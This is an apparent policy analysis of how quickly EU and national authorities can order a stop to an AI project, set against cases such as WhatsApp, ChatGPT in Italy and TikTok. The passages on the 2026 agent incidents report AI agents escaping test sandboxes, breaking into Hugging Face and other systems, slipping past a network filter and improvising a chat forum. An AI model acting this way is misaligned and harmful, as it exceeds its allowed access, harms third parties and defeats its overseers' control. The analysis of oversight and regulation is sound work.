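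The AGCM had a head start because it had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was giving its own assistant an unfair advantage on WhatsApp, and it could add the new terms to that case. It interviewed OpenAI on 20 October and Meta on 22 October, within a week of the change. Competition authorities often get early help from rivals, who have an incentive to complain. Rivals would be much less useful in a safety incident inside an AI company, since they would probably know no more about it than the regulator.

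The AGCM also set shorter deadlines, giving Meta seven days from notification to submit its written defence and ask for a hearing. It issued its order six days after that hearing, while the Commission took 35 days.

Meta's changes slowed the Commission further. When Meta replaced the ban with a fee in March, the Commission had to show that the new terms were just as harmful, and took six weeks to issue revised objections. Meta then offered a month of free access in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The AGCM had decided before Meta made either offer. An AI developer could similarly prolong a slow procedure by offering a new safeguard every few weeks, even if each offer was sincere.

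Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, defended the pace in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), saying that investigations take time because the EU respects the rule of law and the rights of defence. But Italian law also protects those rights. Within four weeks, Meta inspected the AGCM's file six times, submitted a written defence and appeared before the board.

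A better explanation may be the Commission's lack of practice with interim measures. The order against Meta was only its second under the current competition rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. *A rare show of force* (2026), a note by the law firm Houthoff, counts interim measures among the Commission's strongest enforcement tools but says the Commission has historically underused them. A bad experience with an earlier order may also have led the Commission's lawyers to prefer a slow order that survives in court. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a health data company, and the EU court suspended them within months, according to the law firm Steptoe. The judges seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the measures.

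The Commission's order also covers far more people, because it applies across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), while the AGCM could only address effects in Italy. A mistake by the Commission would have affected Meta's business in 30 countries.

### When the Commission takes over a case

The AGCM could finish its case because the Commission left Italy out of the proceedings it opened in early December. Under EU competition rules, national authorities generally lose their power to act on a case once the Commission opens its own. Had the Commission included Italy, the Italian procedure would have ended about two and a half weeks before the order. The Commission added Italy to its case only in April 2026, when the Italian order was almost four months old.

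The two authorities appear to have planned this, since the Italian authority said in its press release (AGCM, *A576*, 2025) that it was coordinating with the Commission. The arrangement worked well here, producing a fast order for one country and a slower one for all the others. In a crisis, the Commission could do a lot of harm by taking over a case that a national authority was days away from deciding.

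### What happened after the orders

Meta objected to both orders. It called the Italian one "fundamentally flawed" and said that AI chatbots strained its systems, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected a similar argument from Meta, along with the claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp. Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May.

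The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms, so Meta had to comply by about 16 June 2026, 244 days after it changed its terms. Steptoe wrote after the deadline that nobody had yet publicly confirmed whether access was back. The measures last until the Commission's final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for ignoring an interim order, and up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the Meta group, which earned €152 billion worldwide in 2024, the maximum fines would be about €15 billion, or €21 million a day. The GDPR fines that the Garante mentioned in its ChatGPT order are capped lower, at €20 million or 4% of annual turnover. A very large company might ignore a small national regulator, but it would find it much harder to defy the Commission.

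### TikTok Lite and the power of a threat

The Commission has done better under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, a version of the TikTok app that had recently appeared in France and Spain and rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission feared that the rewards programme would be addictive, especially for children, and announced that it intended to suspend it by interim measure. TikTok itself suspended the programme within days.

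The Commission never had to issue an order, so the case can be used to measure how long it took to get a result, but not how long it took to issue an order. TikTok would still have had little reason to stop if the Commission had lacked the legal power to force it to. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of important new features before launching them, and the Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so. This made the Commission's argument simple, because it could object to the missing assessment without first proving that the app had harmed anyone.

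TikTok also had little to lose, because the rewards programme was new, ran in two EU countries and was a small part of its business. Meta kept revising its offer over WhatsApp for months, probably because it cared much more about the outcome. An AI company told to stop its most advanced model would, like Meta, have a lot at stake, so a threat alone might achieve little.

The DSA's interim measures are closer to what an AI emergency requires than those in competition law, because they protect users from serious damage. But they apply only to very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest digital companies, also allows interim measures, but only when a company appears to have breached one of the act's listed obligations. Meta was already subject to the act, but Steptoe explains that none of these obligations properly fitted the WhatsApp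 ban, so the Commission had to use general competition rules.

### Training runs and data centres

None of these orders stopped a training run or shut down a data centre. OpenAI blocked users in one country, Meta had to restore its old contract terms, and TikTok withdrew an app feature.

The ChatGPT case came closest, because the Garante objected to the training itself, finding that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using people's data to train its models. But its conditions did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain anything. OpenAI had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for using their data, and choose either consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights. OpenAI chose legitimate interest and gave people a way to object.

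A data protection authority could probably go further. Large language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, much of it about identifiable people, and Article 58(2)(f) lets the authority ban all processing of such data. If a company were training a model in a data centre near Milan, the Garante could forbid it to use personal data, which might in practice halt the run. But the Garante would have to justify the ban as a protection for the people in the data. A judge might reject an order that used privacy law to deal with a different danger, such as a model attacking hospitals or escaping its developer's control. Competition law would fit even less well, since a model can be extremely dangerous without harming competition. The AI Act has its own interim measures, written for AI models.

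Compliance with an order to stop a training run would also be harder to check. In April 2023 anyone in Italy could find out whether OpenAI had obeyed the Garante by trying to open ChatGPT. A training run has no users, so the authority would need access to the company's records or inspectors inside the data centre.

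## The AI Act's powers and their first test, the agent incidents of 2026

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had two ways to restrict a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. It can question the company, test the model and request its withdrawal, and it can fine the company if it refuses. In urgent cases it can also order an interim measure before it opens a formal case.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, soon reported similar break-ins. These incidents were the first test of the Commission's powers under the AI Act. By 4 December, the Commission had sent both companies questions but had not ordered either to stop anything.

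### From written questions to a fine

The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press notes. The Commission's ordinary procedure has four steps.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Ask for documents and information | A fine for not answering, or for a false or incomplete answer |
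| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | A fine for refusing access |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for not complying |
| 101 | Impose the fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An information request can be a simple letter or a formal decision, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. A company could therefore gain time by not answering the first request.

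The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission sets a deadline for access and can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, including the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission normally has to find them through a public call, but it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, which might save weeks. There is no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

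Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not contain this condition, so the Commission could arguably take the strongest measure without an evaluation. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding.

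Article 93 is worded as a power to make requests rather than give orders. A company that declines a request faces a fine, but only at the end of a separate procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time. It can also see the Commission's file, partly through outside lawyers, who have a week to request further disclosure.

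In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days to answer the Commission's questions about the incidents. With the 21 days for written observations added, a fine would take 39 days even if the Commission's own work took no time.

### Interim measures before proceedings open

The faster route is Article 5(3) of the same implementing regulation. It lets the Commission order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose AI model if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests a breach. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

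The text's only example is an order that keeps a model off the market, but the word "including" allows for other measures. Rogue agents would probably fall under the public interest ground. When enforcement began, the Commission listed loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the rules address, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Article 5(3) sets no minimum time for the company to respond, so its text would allow the Commission to sign an order on the day it learned of an incident. The Commission would probably still give the company at least a few days, because EU law gives companies a general right to be heard and a judge might annul an order that ignored it. The article also sets no maximum duration for an order, but after the French ruling on TikTok, the Commission would be wise to include an end date.

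The power applies "before opening proceedings". Read literally, this means the Commission loses the power once it opens a formal case. This is odd, because in competition law the Commission orders interim measures within an open case, as it did with WhatsApp. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it may lose its fastest tool against the conduct those cases cover. It could argue that a new incident is separate conduct, and it would still have Article 93.

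### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

A company that received an interim order would probably challenge its legal basis. Under Article 291 TFEU, the Commission adopts implementing acts to make a law apply uniformly, and the Court of Justice does not let it use them to supplement or amend that law. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 of the AI Act mentions interim measures.

The regulation names two provisions of the AI Act in particular as its basis. One concerns evaluations, and the other, Article 101(6), allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to take a product off the market is hard to fit under either provision. The regulation's opening article does not list interim measures among its subjects, and none of its six recitals explains why the Commission needs them. In competition law, the power to order interim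 measures is in the main law, in Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* cites as the basis for the measures against Meta.

The Commission has a reasonable defence. Parliament and the Council already agreed in Article 93 that it may seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn, so an interim order arguably only lets it take that step earlier. A procedure that takes months would also help little if the harm happened in the first week. The committee of national representatives that oversees these acts also approved the text.

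But legislators chose the word "request", which is weaker than "order". The committee's approval adds little to the Commission's case, since it cannot give the Commission a power that Parliament and the Council withheld. The company's argument looks at least as strong as the Commission's.

A judge might therefore suspend the order, as in the IMS Health case, or the Commission's own lawyers might advise against signing it. The Commission could reduce this risk by sending an Article 93 request on the same day, so that the company would still face a fine if the order were suspended.

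### If the company refuses

That request may be necessary anyway, because Article 101 does not list defying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. The grounds are infringing the AI Act, failing to provide information, failing to comply with an Article 93 measure and refusing to give access for an evaluation. The Commission could fine the company for the underlying infringement, but it would then need full proof rather than a first impression.

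The maximum fine is also lower than in competition law, at 3% of turnover instead of 10%. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. Some AI companies might accept that to finish an important model.

A daily penalty would put more pressure on a company to stop quickly. Article 101 and the implementing regulation's rules on time limits both mention a "periodic penalty payment" in passing. But Article 101 does not specify when the Commission may impose one or how large it may be. The competition rules that applied to Meta specify both.

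### A model still in training

An interim order also requires an apparent breach of the AI Act. The act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions.

Lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether this exemption covers the incidents of 2026 (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; summarised in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that an agent entered service because it escaped from a test. The act's definition supports him, since a system enters service when someone first uses it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents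 to attack Hugging Face.

An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but said the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) offer some support for this view, writing in an Italian law journal that a system loses the research exemption once someone uses it in a real environment with real data. They were discussing research institutions, however, not runaway agents.

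The official's argument depends on an effect in the EU, and it is unclear whether there was one. Euronews reports that the attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, while Hardwareluxx reports that it left customers' other models, datasets and packages untouched. In November the Commission was still asking the companies which incidents had affected the EU.

The Commission has another argument that does not depend on an escape. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

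This argument depends on a duty about development applying even if the act exempts development. The best justification may be that the duty binds a company because it already has a powerful model on the EU market, and then covers how the company builds and tests new versions. A company with nothing on the EU market would remain outside the act.

| Situation | Could the Commission order a stop under the AI Act? |
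|---|---|
| The model is on the EU market | Yes, if the legal basis for interim measures holds |
| An unreleased model escapes and affects the EU | Yes according to the Commission official, no according to Scannell |
| An unreleased model is in contained training at a company that already sells models in the EU | Perhaps, through Article 55, but the official ruled out enforcement during testing |
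| An unreleased model is in contained training at a company with no model on the EU market | Probably not |

The powers are therefore weakest before a model has escaped or reached customers, when a stop would prevent the most harm.

### How the Commission learns of a danger

The AI Act provides for warnings from two sources, independent experts and the companies. The experts form a 60-member scientific panel whose task is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission. In August 2025, a year before its own powers began, the Commission was counting on these alerts to investigate possible violations, MLex reported.

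An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to. It is a weaker signal than the European Central Bank's finding that a bank is failing. Most panel members also work in academia, and none receives regular data from inside every large AI company.

The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, 90 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Euronews, the panel's experts warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents may go unreported.

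Companies must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

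These deadlines help only if the company notices the incident and considers it serious. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had not formally reported this incident or another in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks on RubyGems and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

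The AI Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack met the threshold but that future incidents may not. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

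The AI Office has few people to follow all this. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it employed more than 140 people in June 2026, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have a technical background, especially in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. In August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies at once, though the AI safety unit probably did not handle all of them. If an urgent incident added to this workload, officials would have to drop other cases.

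### What is left for national authorities

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, supervise many of the AI systems that companies build with those models. They can have a dangerous system withdrawn in their own country, but under the act they cannot have the underlying model withdrawn and can only ask the Commission to use its powers over it.

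Their other laws still apply. Police can investigate a computer break-in even if an AI agent carried it out, and a data protection authority can restrict the use of personal data, as the Garante did with ChatGPT.

### The dated record

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent used an unknown flaw in internal software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. Hardwareluxx says the attack began on 9 July, but OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The table's count starts on 11 July. More than 700 agents took part, ECO reports, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

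Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and had disclosed it publicly by 22 July, when LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026) reported it. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek attributes this to a testing partner's configuration error, which had left the models connected to the internet.

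The Indian Express reported that, according to officials speaking on 31 July, both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. OpenAI must therefore have informed the Commission within about two days of discovering its agents' role. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began | Days since enforcement powers began |
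|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 | |
| By 22 July | OpenAI tells the Commission, then the public | 11 at most | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents | 19 | |
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | 22 | 0 |
| 10 August | Interim measures become available | 30 | 8 |
| By 26 August | Commission sends its first information requests | 46 at most | 24 at most |
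| 9 October | Scientific panel holds its special meeting | 90 | 68 |
| 6 November | Commission sends specific questions on the incidents | 118 | 96 |
| 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic have replied | 136 | 114 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings | 146 | 124 |

The August requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and were the Commission's first regulatory move under the act (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the requests concerned copyright. The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name these developers.

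Reports differ on when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bloomberg says October, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* already named both companies on 9 October. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents, after the companies had answered a general request. Her account is first-hand and fits KultureGeek's count of two requests to each company.

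The October reports therefore probably describe the general request. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the same topics as in August (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic may have received the general request in August or only around the start of October. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission was not writing to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among them.

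In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not stop any activity, so the time to an order is still running. By 4 December it had passed both the 68 days the Italian competition authority took in the WhatsApp case and the ten days the Garante took in the ChatGPT case.

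None of these reports mentions an investigation or order by a member state. That is weak evidence that there was none, since a police inquiry or a regulator's letter can stay confidential for months. By contrast, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several US states were investigating, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both companies on 14 October.

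### The companies' own pauses

The companies stopped some of their own work before any European authority asked them to. OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

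On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after Euractiv reported the Commission's first information requests. It did not need the Commission's permission, and the Commission would not have answers about the incidents for another three months. A voluntary pause can take effect faster than any order, but the company decides what the pause covers and when it ends.

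OpenAI had to pause again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within five days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

### A slow authority or a proportionate one

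In the Commission's defence, there was little left to stop by the time it could act. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, 20 days before the enforcement powers began and four weeks before interim measures became available. Both companies had come forward themselves and had paused some of their riskier work. Interim measures require urgency, and judges might not have found any in late August. On 29 July, Virkkunen had already described the Commission's response to the cyber risks of advanced AI as "immediate", citing its contacts with member states and AI companies (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

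The Commission also had reasons to be careful with its first case. A court defeat over the research exemption could weaken the act for years. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could also add to tensions with the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the act fully. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They argued that capable AI systems had already attacked European computer systems.

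The defence explains why the Commission did not order a stop in August, but not why it waited until November to ask specific questions. An information request does not require urgency or an apparent breach, and the incidents were public before the Commission's powers began. Constantin reports that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. The Commission could have asked on 3 August how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU, but it took 96 days from the start of its powers to do so.

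This delay also affects the fast route, interim measures, because the Commission cannot order them without a prima facie finding of infringement, and it can hardly make one without knowing what happened inside the company. The September incident makes the delay harder to excuse, because it showed that OpenAI's agents could still get past their restrictions. The Commission sent its specific questions 47 days after that incident.

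## Which authority would move first against an AI project

In past cases, the Commission has taken from under two days to almost eight months to issue an order, and national authorities' times have also varied widely. The table lists the cases from fastest to slowest and ends with the two that produced no order.

| Case | Trigger | Authority | Time to order | Time to effect | Fate in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
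| TikTok in New Caledonia | Riots begin, 13 May 2024 | French prime minister | 1 day | 2 days | Annulled ten months after the block ended |
| Sale of Banco Popular | Bank asks for an emergency loan, 5 June 2017 | Single Resolution Board and Commission | Under 2 days | Under 2 days | Upheld |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Crash, 10 March 2019 | National authorities, then EASA | 2 days | 2 days | No ruling known |
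| Gazprom Germania | Owner gives up the company, spring 2022 | German economy ministry | Days | Days | No ruling known |
| Vaccine exports | AstraZeneca's warning, 22 January 2021 | Commission | 8 days | 8 days | No ruling known |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | Garante | 10 days | 17 days at most | OpenAI contested the later fine |
| Protective equipment exports | First national curbs, early March 2020 | Commission | About 10 days | About 10 days | No ruling known |
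| Russian central bank assets | Commission proposal, early December 2025 | Council | About 10 days | Assets already frozen | No ruling known |
| Compulsory leave in Spain | State of alarm, 14 March 2020 | Spanish cabinet | 15 days | 16 to 17 days | No ruling known |
| Factory closures in Italy | State of emergency, 31 January 2020 | Italian prime minister | 51 days | 52 to 54 days | No ruling known |
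| WhatsApp in Italy | Meta's new terms, 15 October 2025 | AGCM | 68 days | Not known | No ruling known |
| Gas saving | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Council | 162 days | Voluntary at first | Poland sued, then withdrew |
| Energy revenue cap and levy | Invasion of Ukraine | Council | 224 days | About 280 days for the cap | Still before the EU courts |
| WhatsApp in the rest of the EU | Meta's new terms, 15 October 2025 | Commission | 237 days | 244 days, if Meta met the deadline | Meta has appealed |
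| Gas price cap | Invasion of Ukraine | Council | 301 days | No significant effect at first | No ruling known |
| TikTok Lite | Commission opens a case, April 2024 | Commission | No order | Days | No order to challenge |
| Agent incidents | Attack on Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Commission | None after 146 days | OpenAI began to contain its agents after 9 days | No order to challenge |

The triggers differ in kind, so a difference of a few days between two rows means little.

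### What separates fast orders from slow ones

Eight of the orders came within about ten days, and five of those came from EU bodies, so national authorities are not always faster.

In seven of the eight cases, officials could use an existing power straight away. The ban on transferring Russian assets needed a new regulation, but governments had already spent years discussing those assets. An existing power does not guarantee speed. The Commission has been able to order interim measures in competition cases for two decades, and it still took 237 days in the WhatsApp case.

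Authorities also act faster when few people have to agree. The French prime minister decided alone to block TikTok, and the Garante's president signed the ChatGPT order before his board met. The energy levy needed the votes of at least 15 governments. Banco Popular is a partial exception. Four authorities took part and still finished overnight, but they had prepared together for weeks.

Whether an authority can cut off a service itself mainly affects how soon its order takes effect. New Caledonia's telecommunications office could block TikTok without the company's help, whereas the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, depended on OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT in Italy.

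Who an action harms probably matters as much as any of these factors. TikTok, OpenAI and Boeing are foreign companies, so the officials who acted against them put few jobs at home at risk. Italy's factory closures hurt its own economy, and the government did not order them until thousands of people had died. Banco Popular's investors lost everything, but otherwise the bank could not have opened the next morning. There are too few cases to measure how much each factor contributes.

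### Estimates for four situations

Which authority would move first against an AI project depends mainly on where the project's computers are and where the company sells its models. The time ranges below are inferences from the past cases, and they start on the day the acting authority learns of the danger. "Attack" means that the model is already doing visible damage in Europe, and "warning" means that credible experts or insiders say it soon could.

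| Situation | Likely first order in Europe | After an attack | After a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| European developer training at home | Government order to halt work at the site | 1 to 5 days | Months, if at all |
| US developer training in a member state | Government order to the data centre's operator | 1 to 3 days | 4 to 8 weeks, if at all |
| Model trained abroad and sold in the EU | One country restricts access to the service | 2 to 10 days | 5 months or more |
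| Model trained abroad and not sold in the EU | National orders to disconnect or block, but none against the project itself | 1 to 3 days | Probably none |

The shortest times come from the TikTok block and the 737 MAX grounding, and the ten-day figure comes from the ChatGPT order. For a US developer after a warning, the range is roughly 27 to 51 days. The lower end is the time the AGCM took after opening its WhatsApp case, and the upper end is the time that passed before Italy closed its factories. The five-month figure is based on the Commission's record with the agent incidents.

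### A European developer at home

Mistral, France's leading AI company, has raised €750 million to build a 44-megawatt computing centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, according to Clubic's *Le patron de Mistral répond au pape sur la guerre de l’Europe*. The centre is to hold 13,800 Nvidia chips. Suppose Mistral is training a model there and its agents begin to break into hospital computers.

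Mistral's engineers would probably notice the incident first, though a hospital might. Even if Mistral reported it to the AI Office, French officials might hear of it sooner, because the hospitals would call them for help. The officials may also have their own contacts at Mistral, which has a five-year agreement with Airbus that covers defence.

The French prime minister could invoke exceptional circumstances, as in the TikTok block in New Caledonia. The Conseil d'État approved that doctrine for blocking an online service, so using it against a data centre would be new, but closing one building would restrict far fewer people than the TikTok block did. The French data protection authority could also issue an order like the Italian Garante's. The Commission could try an interim measure, since Mistral sells models in the EU.

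Only France could enforce an order at the site. If it cut the centre's internet connection, the attack from that building would stop within minutes, but training could continue because the chips exchange data over internal cables. Cutting the electricity would stop the training too, though data centres usually have batteries and generators that delay the effect. The quickest method is probably to send police to the control room and have Mistral's engineers end the run.

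The French government could act within a day but would have strong reasons not to. At the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron called for Europe to invest more, decide faster and give its technology companies "their first big contracts" (Boursorama, *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA*, 2026). Given that policy, the government would probably phone Mistral before signing anything. If hospitals were visibly under attack, Mistral would probably stop without an order, possibly within a few hours.

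A company is much less likely to stop voluntarily after only a warning. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called extreme AI risks "science fiction" in February 2026 and described his American competitors' talk of them as a calculated distraction, according to Τα Νέα's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to improve the most advanced models more slowly. Mensch answered "Don't pace", as TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* reports. He may be right that companies in the lead gain from a slowdown. But a French minister warned about a Mistral model would hear from Mistral that the danger was imaginary, and few ministers have staff who could prove otherwise.

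### An American developer in a European data centre

If the developer is American, its engineers might be in California and the chips it uses in a European data centre owned by another company. The host government could then be one of the last to learn of a danger. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order resulted from conversations between US officials and Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers. If an American cloud company noticed something alarming in a European data centre, it might also turn to Washington first.

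Once the host government knew, it could send its order to the data centre's operator, which has staff in the country and would probably obey. The operator may not know what its customer is running, but it can identify the customer's machines and switch them off. If officials cut the internet connection first, the developer's engineers could lose control of the training run while it continued. That risk is worth taking if the model is attacking other computers, but otherwise the operator should switch off the machines first.

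The company could take a saved copy of the model to another country, perhaps before the police arrived. Continuing the training would be harder, because a run on more than 10,000 chips needs another site with that many free chips. An order in one country might therefore delay the largest projects by weeks even if no other country joined in, though a smaller project could resume much sooner.

The host government has no national champion to protect, so the estimated time to act after an attack is shorter than for Mistral. It would still worry about future investment and the reaction in Washington. If there were only a warning, those concerns could easily outweigh a danger that is not yet visible.

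### A model trained abroad and sold in Europe

European police cannot switch off a model that runs in the United States, so European authorities can only order the company to withdraw it from their market or order telecoms companies to block it.

The developer's home government can do more, and it may act first. At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (11.21 pm in Brussels), Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but complied.

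Neither side has said when the government learned of the supposed flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, so the time it took to issue the order is unknown. The directive dealt with access and did not stop any training, but it shows that Washington can end European access to an American model overnight. Anthropic later restored access. In a Le Monde column, Mensch complained that "the decision wasn't taken in Europe, nor for Europeans", according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*.

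British officials might also learn of a danger before the EU does. Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, it tested the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. It does not name an EU authority in that statement.

Within the EU, a national data protection authority would probably be the first to sign an order, as happened in 2023. It would need a reason connected with personal data, such as an attack on hospital records. The Commission would probably take two to six weeks to adopt its first interim measure under the AI Act, even after an attack. It acted on vaccines in eight days, but it was using an established law and the manufacturer had given it the facts. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days just to answer its questions. If the company admitted the facts at once, the Commission might need only a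 week.

### A model that stays off the European market

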